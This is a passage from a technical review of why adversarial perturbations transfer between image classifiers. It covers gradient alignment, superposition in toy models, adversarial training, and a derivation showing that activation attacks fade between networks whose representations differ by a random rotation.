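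This ratio helps correct for the target's resistance, but it may not isolate the effect of direction. An attack with a small perturbation budget fools an adversarially trained network only on photographs where the correct class has a narrow lead. If two such networks have narrow leads on the same photographs, attacks can transfer between them more often even if the cosine similarity is unchanged.

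The same pattern appeared in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, when the researchers replaced only the part that processes the image. Attacks made with either of two adversarially trained image encoders, FARE and SimCLIP, caused errors on 11.6% to 11.8% of questions when the other encoder was in place, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks. FARE and SimCLIP are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an ordinary encoder, so they did not begin as independent models. But their shared starting point cannot fully explain the transfer between them, because attacks made with CLIP itself never transferred to either one.

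With a larger budget of 16, perturbations made on the adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the four ordinary networks 68% to 96% of the time, even though its similarity to them was close to zero. Perturbations made on the ordinary ResNet-50 with the same budget fooled the other three ordinary networks only 3% to 9% of the time. These rates are much lower than the 34% and 41% in *The Scissors Effect*, which used a different attack and also counted ordinary errors.

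*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that a perturbation of this size may harm any classifier by damaging the visible content of an image, whether or not the two models share sensitive directions. The budget alone does not explain the harm, because the ordinary ResNet-50's perturbations had the same budget and did little harm. A small but useful similarity, like the cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues measured, could also produce a score near zero. A third possibility is that the gradients become more similar as the attack moves away from the original photograph.

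### Fine-tuning a source to match another model

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) tried to make a source more similar to other models directly. Their method, "model alignment", matches predictions, unlike the direction alignment defined earlier. They fine-tuned a trained source on its original training photographs for one epoch (one pass through the data) to bring its class probabilities closer to those of a second, independently trained network, the "witness". The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

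Perturbations made on the fine-tuned source transferred better across many attacks, and to networks other than the witness. For each source and target, Ma and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that both models classified correctly and for which direct attacks on both models succeeded, so photographs that were unusually hard to attack could not explain the difference. The target's steepness could not explain it either, because the target was the same before and after the source was fine-tuned.

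One explanation is that the source learned features that the witness and the target also use. Consistent with this, the perturbations gained more of the broad, low-frequency patterns that Ma and colleagues associate with visible content. But the fine-tuning also made the source's loss surface smoother. The table shows the average length of the loss gradient for two sources, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to match a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned to match a smaller transformer.

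| Photographs | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | ViT-B/16 before | ViT-B/16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.029 |
| With random noise | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.029 |
| With a many-step attack | 0.453 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.055 |

A smoother loss surface in the source model can help attacks transfer by making the gradient's direction more consistent, so that the attack is less likely to end at a sharp peak that only the source has. A shorter gradient does not by itself improve transfer, because the attack rescales the gradient or uses only its signs. On one photograph, Ma and colleagues found such a sharp peak around the original source's perturbation, which did not transfer, and a flatter surface around the fine-tuned source's perturbation, which did. They chose that photograph because fine-tuning had helped, so the example illustrates the mechanism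 but does not show how common it is.

The smoothing may have little to do with the witness. The witness's probabilities are "soft labels", which give some weight to several classes instead of all of it to one, and training on soft labels tends to smooth a network wherever the labels come from. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing this source model with one made equally smooth by soft labels that contain no information about another model. If the second model's attacks transferred just as well, that level of transfer would not require similarity to the witness.

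### Training models to be different

Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that attacks transfer because separately trained networks extract features that are nearly linear transformations of one another. When they trained networks with a penalty on the correlation between the networks' internal features, attacks transferred less often. This supports the view that shared features help cause transfer. Because the penalty does not act directly on the gradients, the reduction in transfer does not by itself show how much the angle between the networks' gradients changed.

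Classifiers usually separate the classes more and more from layer to layer. In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) instead encouraged the hidden layers to keep examples of different classes close together, or "entangled". The resulting networks had gradients that pointed in inconsistent directions from one network to another, and attacks transferred poorly between them.

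When transfer drops, the two models may no longer share harmful directions, or they may still share them but the source model's gradient no longer points to them. Tramèr and colleagues found such misleading gradients after an early form of adversarial training. Perturbations made on a third, ordinary model can help distinguish the two cases. If they fool both modified models, the two still share harmful directions.

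### Alignment along the attack's path

The gradients at the original image determine only the first step of a many-step attack. Let the steps be $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T$, and let $x_{k-1}$ be the point from which step $\delta_k$ starts. If each step is short, the total rise in the target's loss is approximately

$$\ell_t(x_T)-\ell_t(x_0)\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^{T}\delta_k\cdot g_t(x_{k-1}).$$

If both models' gradients were constant, every term would involve the same two directions, and the cosine at the original image would be enough. On a curved surface, the target's gradient after a total displacement $d$ is approximately $g_t(x_0)+H_td$, where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The source's gradient changes in the same way, with its own matrix. Two gradients that are almost orthogonal at the original image can therefore become either more aligned or less aligned as the attack proceeds.

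For example, suppose an attack takes ten steps of length 1 and the target's gradient always has length 1. If the cosine between the step and the target's gradient is 0.02 every time, the target's loss rises by 0.2. If the cosine starts at 0.02 and increases by 0.02 with each step, the loss rises by 1.1. Measuring the cosine only at the original photograph would give 0.02 for both attacks.

In Ma and colleagues' table, the original ResNet-50's loss gradient was eight times as long after the attack as before it. Part of this increase comes from the loss function, whose gradient grows as the network becomes less confident of the right answer, even if the network is linear. That growth changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so the increase alone does not show how far the direction changed.

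*The Scissors Effect* tests alignment along the path by changing the attack while keeping both models fixed. It mainly studies a common addition to attacks, which randomly resizes the image before computing each gradient. This raised the average error rate of four ordinary targets from 44.0% to 58.6% when the source was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the source was an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

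The researchers first looked for an explanation in the gradients at the original image, measuring the cosine between the signs of the source's and target's gradients with and without resizing. For ordinary sources, resizing raised the cosine by an average of 0.0053, which means that about 400 more of the 150,528 signs in a 224 by 224 colour photograph agreed. For adversarially trained sources, it lowered the cosine by an average of 0.0004, or about 30 fewer matching signs. Neither change looks large enough to explain a shift of 10 to 15 percentage points in the error rate.

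The change in alignment at the original image also did not predict which photographs resizing would affect. Across eight source-target pairs, its correlation with whether resizing changed the outcome for a photograph had a median magnitude of 0.02 and was not statistically significant in any pair. When alignment was averaged over the attack's ten steps instead, the median was 0.22 and the correlation was significant in all eight pairs. In every pair, resizing also moved this average in the same direction as the target's error rate.

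These results favour measuring along the path, but the score of eight out of eight overstates the advantage. That score is for whole pairs, whereas measuring at the original image failed for individual photographs. When the researchers compared whole pairs at the original image, alignment increased for all three pairs with an ordinary source and decreased for eight of the nine with an adversarially trained source, which also matches the general pattern. The eight pairs are also not independent tests, because resizing tends to help every ordinary source and harm every adversarially trained one. For individual photographs, a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

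The average lead of the target's correct class along the path correlated more strongly with the outcome, at 0.34. This correlation is less informative about direction, because a transferred attack succeeds exactly when that lead disappears.

The researchers suggest that resizing has opposite effects because it removes noise only from gradients that are already noisy. They compared the average of 20 gradients computed with resizing to a single gradient computed without it. The average had 6% of the single gradient's variance for the ordinary ResNet-50, but 138% for the adversarially trained one. Resizing displaced the gradient by about 92% or 93% of its length in both models, so only the ordinary model had a reduction in noise to offset the displacement.

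The ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 8 does not fit this explanation. Resizing reduced the variance of its noisy gradient to 3%, yet the errors its attacks caused on Swin-B fell from 44.4% to 37.8%. A formula derived from the same reasoning predicted that resizing would harm transfer from all seven new sources tested, but transfer improved for five of them.

Of these interventions, resizing comes closest to isolating the effect of direction, because both models keep the same weights, boundaries and leads on the original photographs. But perturbations within the same $L_\infty$ budget can still differ in $L_2$ length, and attacks that take different paths reach points where the target's loss surface differs in steepness. Retraining only the source has the same limitations and also changes the source's smoothness. Adversarially training both models also changes the target's steepness and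 its lead on each image, so a higher transfer rate between such models is weaker evidence about the angle between their gradients.

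## Small classifiers that must compress their features

Nobody can read the sensitive direction off the weights of a large image network, and retraining the network changes several of its properties at once. Small linear classifiers avoid both problems. The classifiers described here have fewer internal dimensions than features, which are properties of the input that the model represents as directions in its internal space. Storing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap, is called superposition.

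### Seven arrows on a sheet of paper

Seven arrows of length 1, one for each class, start at the same point on a plane and are evenly spaced like the spokes of a wheel. Neighbouring arrows are about 51 degrees apart. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so the seven arrows cannot all be at right angles.

Evidence for a class moves the internal representation from the centre along that class's arrow. Each class's score is the dot product of its arrow with the point reached. One unit of evidence for class 1 gives class 1 a score of 1, but also gives the two neighbouring classes 0.62 each, the next two −0.22 each and the two furthest −0.90 each. These unwanted contributions, called interference, do no harm here because class 1 still has the highest score.

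Interference causes errors when several classes have evidence at the same time. With 1.0 units of evidence for class 1 and 0.9 for class 3, the representation lies between their arrows, close to the arrow of class 2. Class 2 then scores 1.18, compared with 0.80 for class 1 and 0.68 for class 3, although there is no evidence for class 2. Superposition therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active in any one input. An attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary inputs rarely contain.

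### The toy task

In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025, revised with new experiments in 2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small classifiers that have to use superposition. The input $x$ consists of $k$ groups of numbers, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1.

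A linear encoder compresses the input to $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $k$, and a linear decoder turns these into $k$ scores:

$$h=W_e x,\qquad z=W_d h.$$

Column $i$ of $W_e$, written $v_i$, is the direction in which the $i$th input moves the representation. Row $a$ of $W_d$, written $w_a$, is the readout for class $a$. After training, all the columns belonging to one class pointed the same way and the readout for that class matched them, so each class has a single direction, like the arrows on the sheet of paper.

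As the picture suggests, the classifier was much more accurate when its inputs were sparse. With seven classes, three inputs per class and two internal dimensions, its accuracy rose from 34% when none of the inputs were zero to 98% when 98% of them were zero.

The correct class depends only on the sums, so the researchers could recompute it after any perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer changed and the correct class did not. This excludes attacks that work by removing the evidence for the correct class.

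### The best perturbation

Suppose an attacker wants the model to answer class $b$ instead of class $a$. The lead of $b$ over $a$ is

$$z_b-z_a=(w_b-w_a)\cdot h.$$

A perturbation $\delta$ of the input changes $h$ by $W_e\delta$, and so changes the lead by

$$(w_b-w_a)\cdot W_e\delta=\delta\cdot W_e^\top(w_b-w_a).$$

The vector that multiplies $\delta$ is the gradient of the lead, so the best perturbation under an $L_2$ budget is

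$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_b-w_a).$$

This is the first proposition of Stevinson and colleagues, and it holds at every input because the model is linear. The attack changes input number $i$ in proportion to $v_i\cdot(w_b-w_a)$, the overlap between that input's arrow and the difference between the two classes' readouts. If all the arrows were at right angles to each other, the attack would change only the inputs of classes $a$ and $b$. With superposition, it also changes the inputs of unrelated classes.

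The revised paper describes two models with three classes, two internal dimensions and one input number per class. In both, the readouts equal the encoder columns:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Model B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

Take the input (1, 0, 0), which contains evidence only for class 1. Both models give the three classes scores of 1, 0 and 0.71. To make Model A answer class 3, we calculate $w_3-w_1=(-0.29,\,0.71)$ and take its dot product with each column, which gives

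$$\delta\propto(-0.29,\;0.71,\;0.29).$$

The largest entry belongs to class 2, so the best perturbation for making Model A output class 3 mostly adds evidence for class 2. This works because it moves the representation towards the arrow of class 3. A perturbation of length 0.36 changes the input to about (0.87, 0.31, 0.13) and makes the scores of classes 1 and 3 equal. A slightly longer one makes the model output class 3, although the correct class is still clearly class 1.

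If the three arrows were at right angles in three dimensions, the best perturbation would be proportional to (−1, 0, 1) and would need a length of 0.71. At that length, classes 1 and 3 would have equal evidence, so any longer perturbation would also change the correct class. Superposition makes the attack shorter and lets it leave the correct class unchanged.

For Model B, the best perturbation towards class 3 is proportional to (−0.29, −0.71, 0.29), which has a cosine of −0.49 with Model A's. Adding Model A's perturbation to Model B's input increases the lead of class 1 over class 3 from 0.29 to 0.44, so the attack moves Model B further from that error. Both models correctly classify inputs with a single active class, and both use the whole plane. The attack fails to transfer because Model B's arrow for class 3 lies on the opposite side of class 1 from Model A's.

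### Testing the formula

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with successful attacks found by projected gradient descent. They trained five models of each size and made 1,000 attacks on each model.

| Classes | Internal dimensions | Average cosine with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 |

Random perturbations had an average cosine of zero. Adding a ReLU and an offset to the decoder gave the same 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger sizes. A method that only estimates the gradient from the model's outputs also came close, with cosines of 0.86 and 0.79.

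An independent replication in 2026 obtained 1.00 for all three sizes. The replicators let each attack continue until it found the best perturbation, whereas the original attacks stopped as soon as the answer changed. They also added a stricter baseline of only the random perturbations that fooled the model, which had cosines of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 with the formula. Part of the agreement therefore comes from selecting successful attacks, especially in two dimensions, where there are few ways to cross a boundary.

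A gradient attack on a linear model follows the gradient whether or not the model's features overlap, so high cosines are expected. Varying the overlap is a better test of whether superposition causes the vulnerability. The next table shows the percentage of inputs classified correctly under attack as the number of classes per internal dimension rises.

| Classes per dimension | Two dimensions, original | Two dimensions, replication | Five dimensions, original | Five dimensions, replication |
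|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Both teams found that accuracy under attack falls steadily as the model has to compress more. The replicators attribute their higher figures in two dimensions to training for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. They attribute most of their lower figures in five dimensions to a stronger attack, which restarted five times from random points.

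Stevinson and colleagues also conclude that, when the number of classes per dimension is the same, a model with more dimensions is more robust. The replication supports this only at four classes per dimension. Its five-dimensional models were less robust than its two-dimensional ones at one and two classes per dimension, and almost equally robust at three.

In another experiment, the researchers kept one class's arrow at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts.

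### Rotating the features

The second proposition of Stevinson and colleagues concerns models whose arrows differ only by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which is a rotation or a reflection. If the second model's encoder is $QW_e$ and its readouts are $Qw_a$ and $Qw_b$, its best perturbation is

$$(QW_e)^\top(Qw_b-Qw_a)=W_e^\top Q^\top Q(w_b-w_a)=W_e^\top(w_b-w_a),$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. Turning the sheet of paper moves every arrow but leaves the angles between them unchanged. For example, a quarter turn moves Model A's arrows to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71), but the best perturbation towards class 3 is still proportional to (−0.29, 0.71, 0.29).

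The rotation in the encoder cancels the one in the decoder, so the two models give identical scores for every input. All input-space attacks therefore transfer perfectly between them, not only the best ones. A vector added directly to the activations is not guaranteed to transfer.

Attacks transfer fully between these classifiers only if the models' feature vectors have the same lengths and the same angles between them, but their absolute orientation does not matter. This depends on each readout matching its encoder columns. If they could differ, one model could stretch its internal space and undo the stretch in the decoder. Its features would then be at different angles, but the best perturbations would be the same.

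### Why correlated data make attacks transfer

The task doesn't determine which classes should be neighbours. Seven evenly spaced arrows can go round the circle in 360 orders, treating rotations and mirror images as the same. If the inputs are independent, no order is better than another, and two training runs will usually end with different orders.

Stevinson and colleagues changed this by making some classes active at the same time. In the "paired" condition, each class had a partner that was active whenever it was. In the "global" condition, the classes formed a cycle, and each input had a random position on it that made nearby classes more likely to be active. They listed the cosines between all pairs of class arrows in each model, then calculated the correlation between two models' lists. Rotating a model does not affect this measure.

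| Data | Similarity of angles, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity of angles, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Transfer rate, 2026 version | Transfer rate, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% | 18% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% | 32% |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% | 94% |

The 2026 rates are averages over 45 pairs of models per condition, and the 2025 rates are averages over 25 pairs with seven classes in two dimensions. The two models in each pair differed only in their random seeds.

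Global correlations relate all the classes to one another, so they leave little freedom except to rotate or reflect the whole arrangement, which does not affect the attack. Pairing the classes constrains only the angle between the two classes in each pair. That is 3 of 15 angles with six classes but only 45 of 4,005 with 90 classes, which probably explains why pairing raises the similarity so little in the larger models.

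The results fit the explanation well, but the three conditions may differ in more than the angles. Correlations also change which classes are active together in a typical input. This changes how large a lead the correct class has, which affects how easily an attack succeeds. Within the paired condition, transfer rates varied widely between pairs of models, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in the 2025 version. Checking whether the pairs with the most similar angles also had the highest transfer rates would test the explanation with the type of data held fixed.

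The replicators found the same order, with both similarity and transfer rising from uncorrelated to paired to globally correlated data. Their values for the paired and global conditions differed from the originals, which they attributed to different parameter choices.

The two studies disagree more on how correlations determine the angles between features. Stevinson and colleagues say that features that are often active together move into positions where they interfere least. The replicators saw this only in models with spare capacity, where correlated features stayed nearly perpendicular. In narrower models, correlated features moved closer together as the correlation grew stronger, until each pair shared one direction and only about three directions remained.

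Representing two classes with the same direction saves space, but a model cannot tell them apart if their vectors point exactly the same way. The explanation of transfer holds whether or not classes share a direction, because it requires only that the data push separately trained models towards the same angles.

### Image networks with a narrow last layer

Real networks have no ready-made list of features, so Stevinson and colleagues got as close as possible to the toy task by giving image classifiers a bottleneck just before the output. The bottleneck compresses everything the network has computed to $m$ numbers, and the network then decodes these into class scores. The angles between the readouts show how much the classes interfere.

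The revised paper tests whether these angles predict what an attack on the pixels does. For each attack from one class to another, the researchers used the readouts to predict how much every other class should be involved, then correlated this prediction with a profile measured from the actual perturbation. They left out the original and target classes, which any attack would involve. The table shows results for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 2 brightness steps.

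| Bottleneck dimensions | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Correlation between predicted and measured profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The readouts predict the attack well when the bottleneck is narrow and poorly when there is one dimension per class. Two other architectures showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 for ResNet-50 and from 0.70 to 0.15 for MLP-Mixer.

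Accuracy under attack, however, hardly changes. In the toy models, giving each class its own dimension removed almost all the vulnerability, but the image network with ten dimensions is about as easy to fool as the one with two. Its weakness must therefore come largely from something other than overlap among the class readouts, perhaps from earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability to attack is not just a result of reduced capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images did fall as the bottleneck narrowed, from 77.2% to 50.2%. But under attack all four networks were already close to the 10% expected from guessing, so an attack budget of this size could not have revealed much difference between them.

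The evidence for transfer between these networks is weaker than in the toy task. In the 2025 version, the researchers trained five vision transformers from different seeds, froze them, and then added bottlenecks. Attacks transferred more often between seeds when the bottleneck was narrower. But the networks with two-dimensional bottlenecks classified only 54% of ordinary images correctly, and such poor classifiers may be easy to fool with many kinds of perturbation. The 2026 version reports that the interference patterns were consistent across seeds but gives no transfer rates for the vision transformers.

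Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had arrows close together in every network. The researchers think the networks share this arrangement because networks trained on the same photographs confuse the same classes. They tested this with a transformer that had already learned from about 15 million ImageNet photographs and made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10. Its arrows were about evenly spaced, and their order varied randomly from one training run to the next. The second proposition implies that attacks that depend on this order should transfer less well between such networks, but the researchers did not measure this.

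### Adversarial training and the amount of superposition

If overlapping features make a model vulnerable, training it to resist attacks should reduce the overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy models trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct all 100. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active, and measured the damage from perturbations 10% as long as the input.

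Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per hidden unit, but dropped temporarily when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training made the models represent fewer features and roughly halved the average interference between them, although the overall pattern of overlaps stayed similar. The training also made some models more robust than expected from their number of features alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that vulnerability also depends on how the features are arranged.

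To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18s adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. The true features of such a network are unknown, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They know of no other likely cause, but adversarial training could also make the activations easier to reconstruct in other ways, such as by concentrating them in fewer dimensions.

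Gorton and Lewis also found that, in the last group of layers, many-step attacks activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as ordinary images did, while one-step attacks activated only 1.02 times as many. The many-step result fits the idea that attacks work through many small overlaps. They acknowledge that they cannot change superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot tell how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

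Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features". If $p_i$ is the share of the total activation that belongs to dictionary entry $i$, the count is

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Fifty equally active entries give $F=50$, and $F is lower if a few of them dominate. The measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

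Adversarial training made the networks more robust on tasks with two classes and raised their feature count to as much as twice its original value, but it lowered the count by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, whereas those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks use spare capacity to add protective features and drop features when capacity is short.

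The two sets of results may be compatible. The toy models of Gorton and Lewis have five times as many features as hidden units, and their ResNet-18s had to distinguish 1,000 classes, so both were probably short of capacity. But the gains that Bereska and colleagues measured show that more superposition does not always mean less robustness. Counting features is not enough, because Models A and B have the same number of features in the same plane but different best perturbations. Neither paper tested whether adversarial training makes separately trained models arrange their features more alike, which is what matters for transfer.

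### A vulnerable model without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They demonstrate this with a network that adds two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo $P$, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by $P$. Each number enters the network as a list of $P$ entries, with a single 1 marking its value and zeros elsewhere.

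The trained network solves the task with trigonometry. Its encoder turns each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and later layers combine these to find the sum. The sines and cosines have directions at right angles to each other, so there is no superposition, and the network gets every sum correct. But small changes spread over the whole list for $a$ can corrupt them and lead to a wrong sum.

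The researchers used this understanding to construct attacks from waves at the network's frequencies, without computing any gradients. For the sum 0 + 0, this attack succeeded with a perturbation of length 0.22, compared with 0.17 for projected gradient descent and 0.97 for changing a single entry. After training the network to resist small perturbations, attacks needed larger ones to succeed, but the successful attacks still exploited the same frequencies.

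None of these attacks transferred to networks that had learned different frequencies, for example because of a different random seed. Waves that complete different whole numbers of cycles over the list are orthogonal, unless their frequencies are aliases of each other. A perturbation built only from the source's frequencies therefore has no effect on the target's sines and cosines, whatever its size. Many sets of frequencies solve the task, and nothing in the data makes two networks learn the same set.

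## Two networks that compute the same function in rotated coordinates

Attacks don't transfer between the modular-addition networks because the networks learned different frequencies. Attacks on activations, rather than inputs, can also fail to transfer between networks that give the same output for every input. Gupta and colleagues prove this for two networks that differ only in the coordinates of their internal representation.

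### The original network and its twin

The original network computes $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ activations and $w$ is the readout. To build its twin, take an orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation or reflection, whose inverse equals its transpose) and set

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^\top w.$$

For any vector $v$, $(Q^\top w)\cdot v=w\cdot(Qv)$. The twin's output is therefore

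$$\tilde f(x)=(Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))=w\cdot(QQ^{-1}\phi(x))=w\cdot\phi(x)=f(x).$$

The same steps work for a perturbed input $x+\delta$:

$$\tilde f(x+\delta)=w\cdot\phi(x+\delta)=f(x+\delta).$$

As with the rotated classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, every input-space attack therefore does identical harm to both networks, whatever its size.

Now add the same vector $d$ to both representations. The two scores become

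$$\text{original: } w\cdot(\phi(x)+d)=f(x)+w\cdot d,$$

$$\text{twin: } (Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)+d)=f(x)+w\cdot(Qd).$$

The twin responds to $d$ as the original would respond to $Qd$.

For example, let $w=(3,4)$ and $\phi(x)=(-2,-1)$, which gives a score of −10. Let $Q$ rotate vectors a quarter turn clockwise. The twin then has representation $(-1,2)$ and readout $(4,-3)$, which also give a score of −10. The attacker wants to make the score positive with a vector of length 3.

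| Vector added to the representation | Original's score | Twin's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −10 |
| (1.8, 2.4), the best attack on the original | 5 | −10 |
| (2.4, −1.8), the best attack on the twin | −10 | 5 |
| (2.97, 0.42), halfway between the two | 0.6 | 0.6 |

### The harm that survives a random rotation

Suppose that raising the score is what harms the network. Under an $L_2$ budget $\varepsilon$, the best attack on the original is $d=\varepsilon w/\lVert w\rVert$, which raises its score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. The same vector raises the twin's score by $\varepsilon\,w\cdot(Qw)/\lVert w\rVert$. The transfer ratio is therefore

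$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}=u\cdot(Qu),\qquad u=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

This is also the cosine of the angle between the two readouts, $w$ and $Q^\top w$, because they have the same length.

Gupta and colleagues assume that $Q$ is a random rotation, meaning an orthogonal matrix drawn uniformly from all rotations and reflections, independently of $w$. Then $Qu$ is equally likely to point in any direction, so if we place the first axis along $u$, $R$ is the first coordinate of a random unit vector.

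Its distribution follows from slicing the unit sphere. The points whose first coordinate is $r$ form a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and dimension $H-2$, with an area proportional to $(1-r^2)^{(H-2)/2}$. The band between $r$ and $r+dr$ has a width of $dr/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ along the surface. Multiplying the area by the width gives the density

$$p(r)=C_H(1-r^2)^{(H-3)/2},\qquad C_H=\frac{\Gamma(H/2)}{\sqrt\pi\,\Gamma((H-1)/2)},$$

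for $r$ between −1 and 1. Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and $C_H$ makes the total probability 1. In three dimensions all values of $R$ are equally likely, but as $H$ grows the density gathers around zero.

The mean of $R$ is zero and its variance is $1/H$, as for any coordinate of a random unit vector. Integrating $|r|$ against the density gives the average size of the ratio:

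$$\mathbb E|R|=\frac{2C_H}{H-1}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

To bound the chance of a large ratio, we can generate a random unit vector by drawing $H$ independent standard normal numbers and dividing them by the length of the list. This gives $R=Z/\sqrt{Z^2+S}$, where $Z$ is one of the numbers and $S$ is the sum of the squares of the others. The event $|R|\ge t$ is then the same as $Z^2\ge S\,t^2/(1-t^2)$. For a given $S$, the standard bound $\Pr(|Z|\ge a)\le2e^{-a^2/2}$ limits its probability to $2\exp\left(-\tfrac{S\,t^2}{2(1-t^2)}\right)$. Averaging over $S$ gives

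$$\Pr(|R|\ge t)\;\le\;2(1-t^2)^{(H-1)/2}\;\le\;2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}.$$

| Dimensions $H$ | Average size of $R$ | Bound on the chance that $\lvert R\rvert\ge0.1$ | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.035 | 16% | about 2% |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | 2.6 in a billion | about 0.14 in a billion |

The attacker's vector pushes the twin in the intended direction half the time, because $Q$ and $-Q$ are equally likely and give ratios of opposite sign. When $R$ is 0.012, the vector must be about 80 times as long to do the same harm to the twin. When $R$ is negative, a longer vector pushes the twin further in the wrong direction. Reversing the vector corrects the direction but doesn't make the effect any stronger.

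An $L_\infty$ budget changes little. The best attack then uses only the signs of the weights, and if the weights are normally distributed around zero, its cosine with $w$ is about 0.8. It therefore harms the original slightly less than an $L_2$ attack of the same length, and the typical ratio rises by a factor of only 1.25.

$R$ is the same for every input, because $w\cdot(Qd)$ does not depend on $x$. Testing one vector on a thousand inputs therefore gives a single draw of $R$, and an experimenter needs many pairs of networks to see the distribution of $R$.

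Let $g$ be the function computed by any layers after the representation. The twin's output under attack is $g(\phi(x)+Qd)$, where $Qd$ has the same length as $d$ but a random direction. The attack therefore affects the twin exactly as random noise of that length would affect the original. Such noise can cause errors in a nonlinear network, as it did in the ImageNet networks of Liu and colleagues. Because a large enough vector may fool the twin even when the two networks share no sensitive direction, random vectors of the same length are the right baseline for measuring transfer.

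### When the harm is equal

Gupta and colleagues' discussion is imprecise on two points. One is how quickly transfer fades as the representation's width $H$ grows. The typical harm falls only as $1/\sqrt H$, while the chance of large harm falls exponentially. Going from 512 to 4,096 dimensions divides the typical ratio by less than three, but it cuts the chance of a ratio of 0.1 or more from about 2% to almost nothing.

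The other is the condition for equal harm. A given vector $d$ harms both networks equally if $w\cdot(Qd)=w\cdot d$, or

$$(Q^\top w-w)\cdot d=0.$$

A vector can do equal harm to both networks even when $Q^\top w\neq w$. If the two readouts differ, every vector orthogonal to their difference does equal harm, and these vectors span $H-1$ dimensions. The readouts must be identical only if every vector is to do equal harm. The best attack on the original points along $w$, and it can do full harm to the twin only if $Qw=w$.

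Some vectors that harm both networks equally are strong attacks. The one halfway between the readouts does $\sqrt{(1+R)/2}$ of the maximum harm to each network, or about 71% when the readouts are nearly orthogonal. The vector $(2.97,0.42)$ in the example is of this kind. In two or more dimensions, a vector chosen without knowledge of $Q$ has zero probability of doing exactly equal harm.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, gives the condition as aligned bases, meaning that the two networks use matching coordinates. The linear model requires less. The best attack transfers fully as long as $Qw=w$, even if $Q$ changes every direction perpendicular to $w$.

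### Undoing the rotation

An attacker who knows $Q$ can add $Q^{-1}d$ to the twin's representation instead of $d$:

$$(Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)+Q^{-1}d)=w\cdot(\phi(x)+d)=f(x)+w\cdot d.$$

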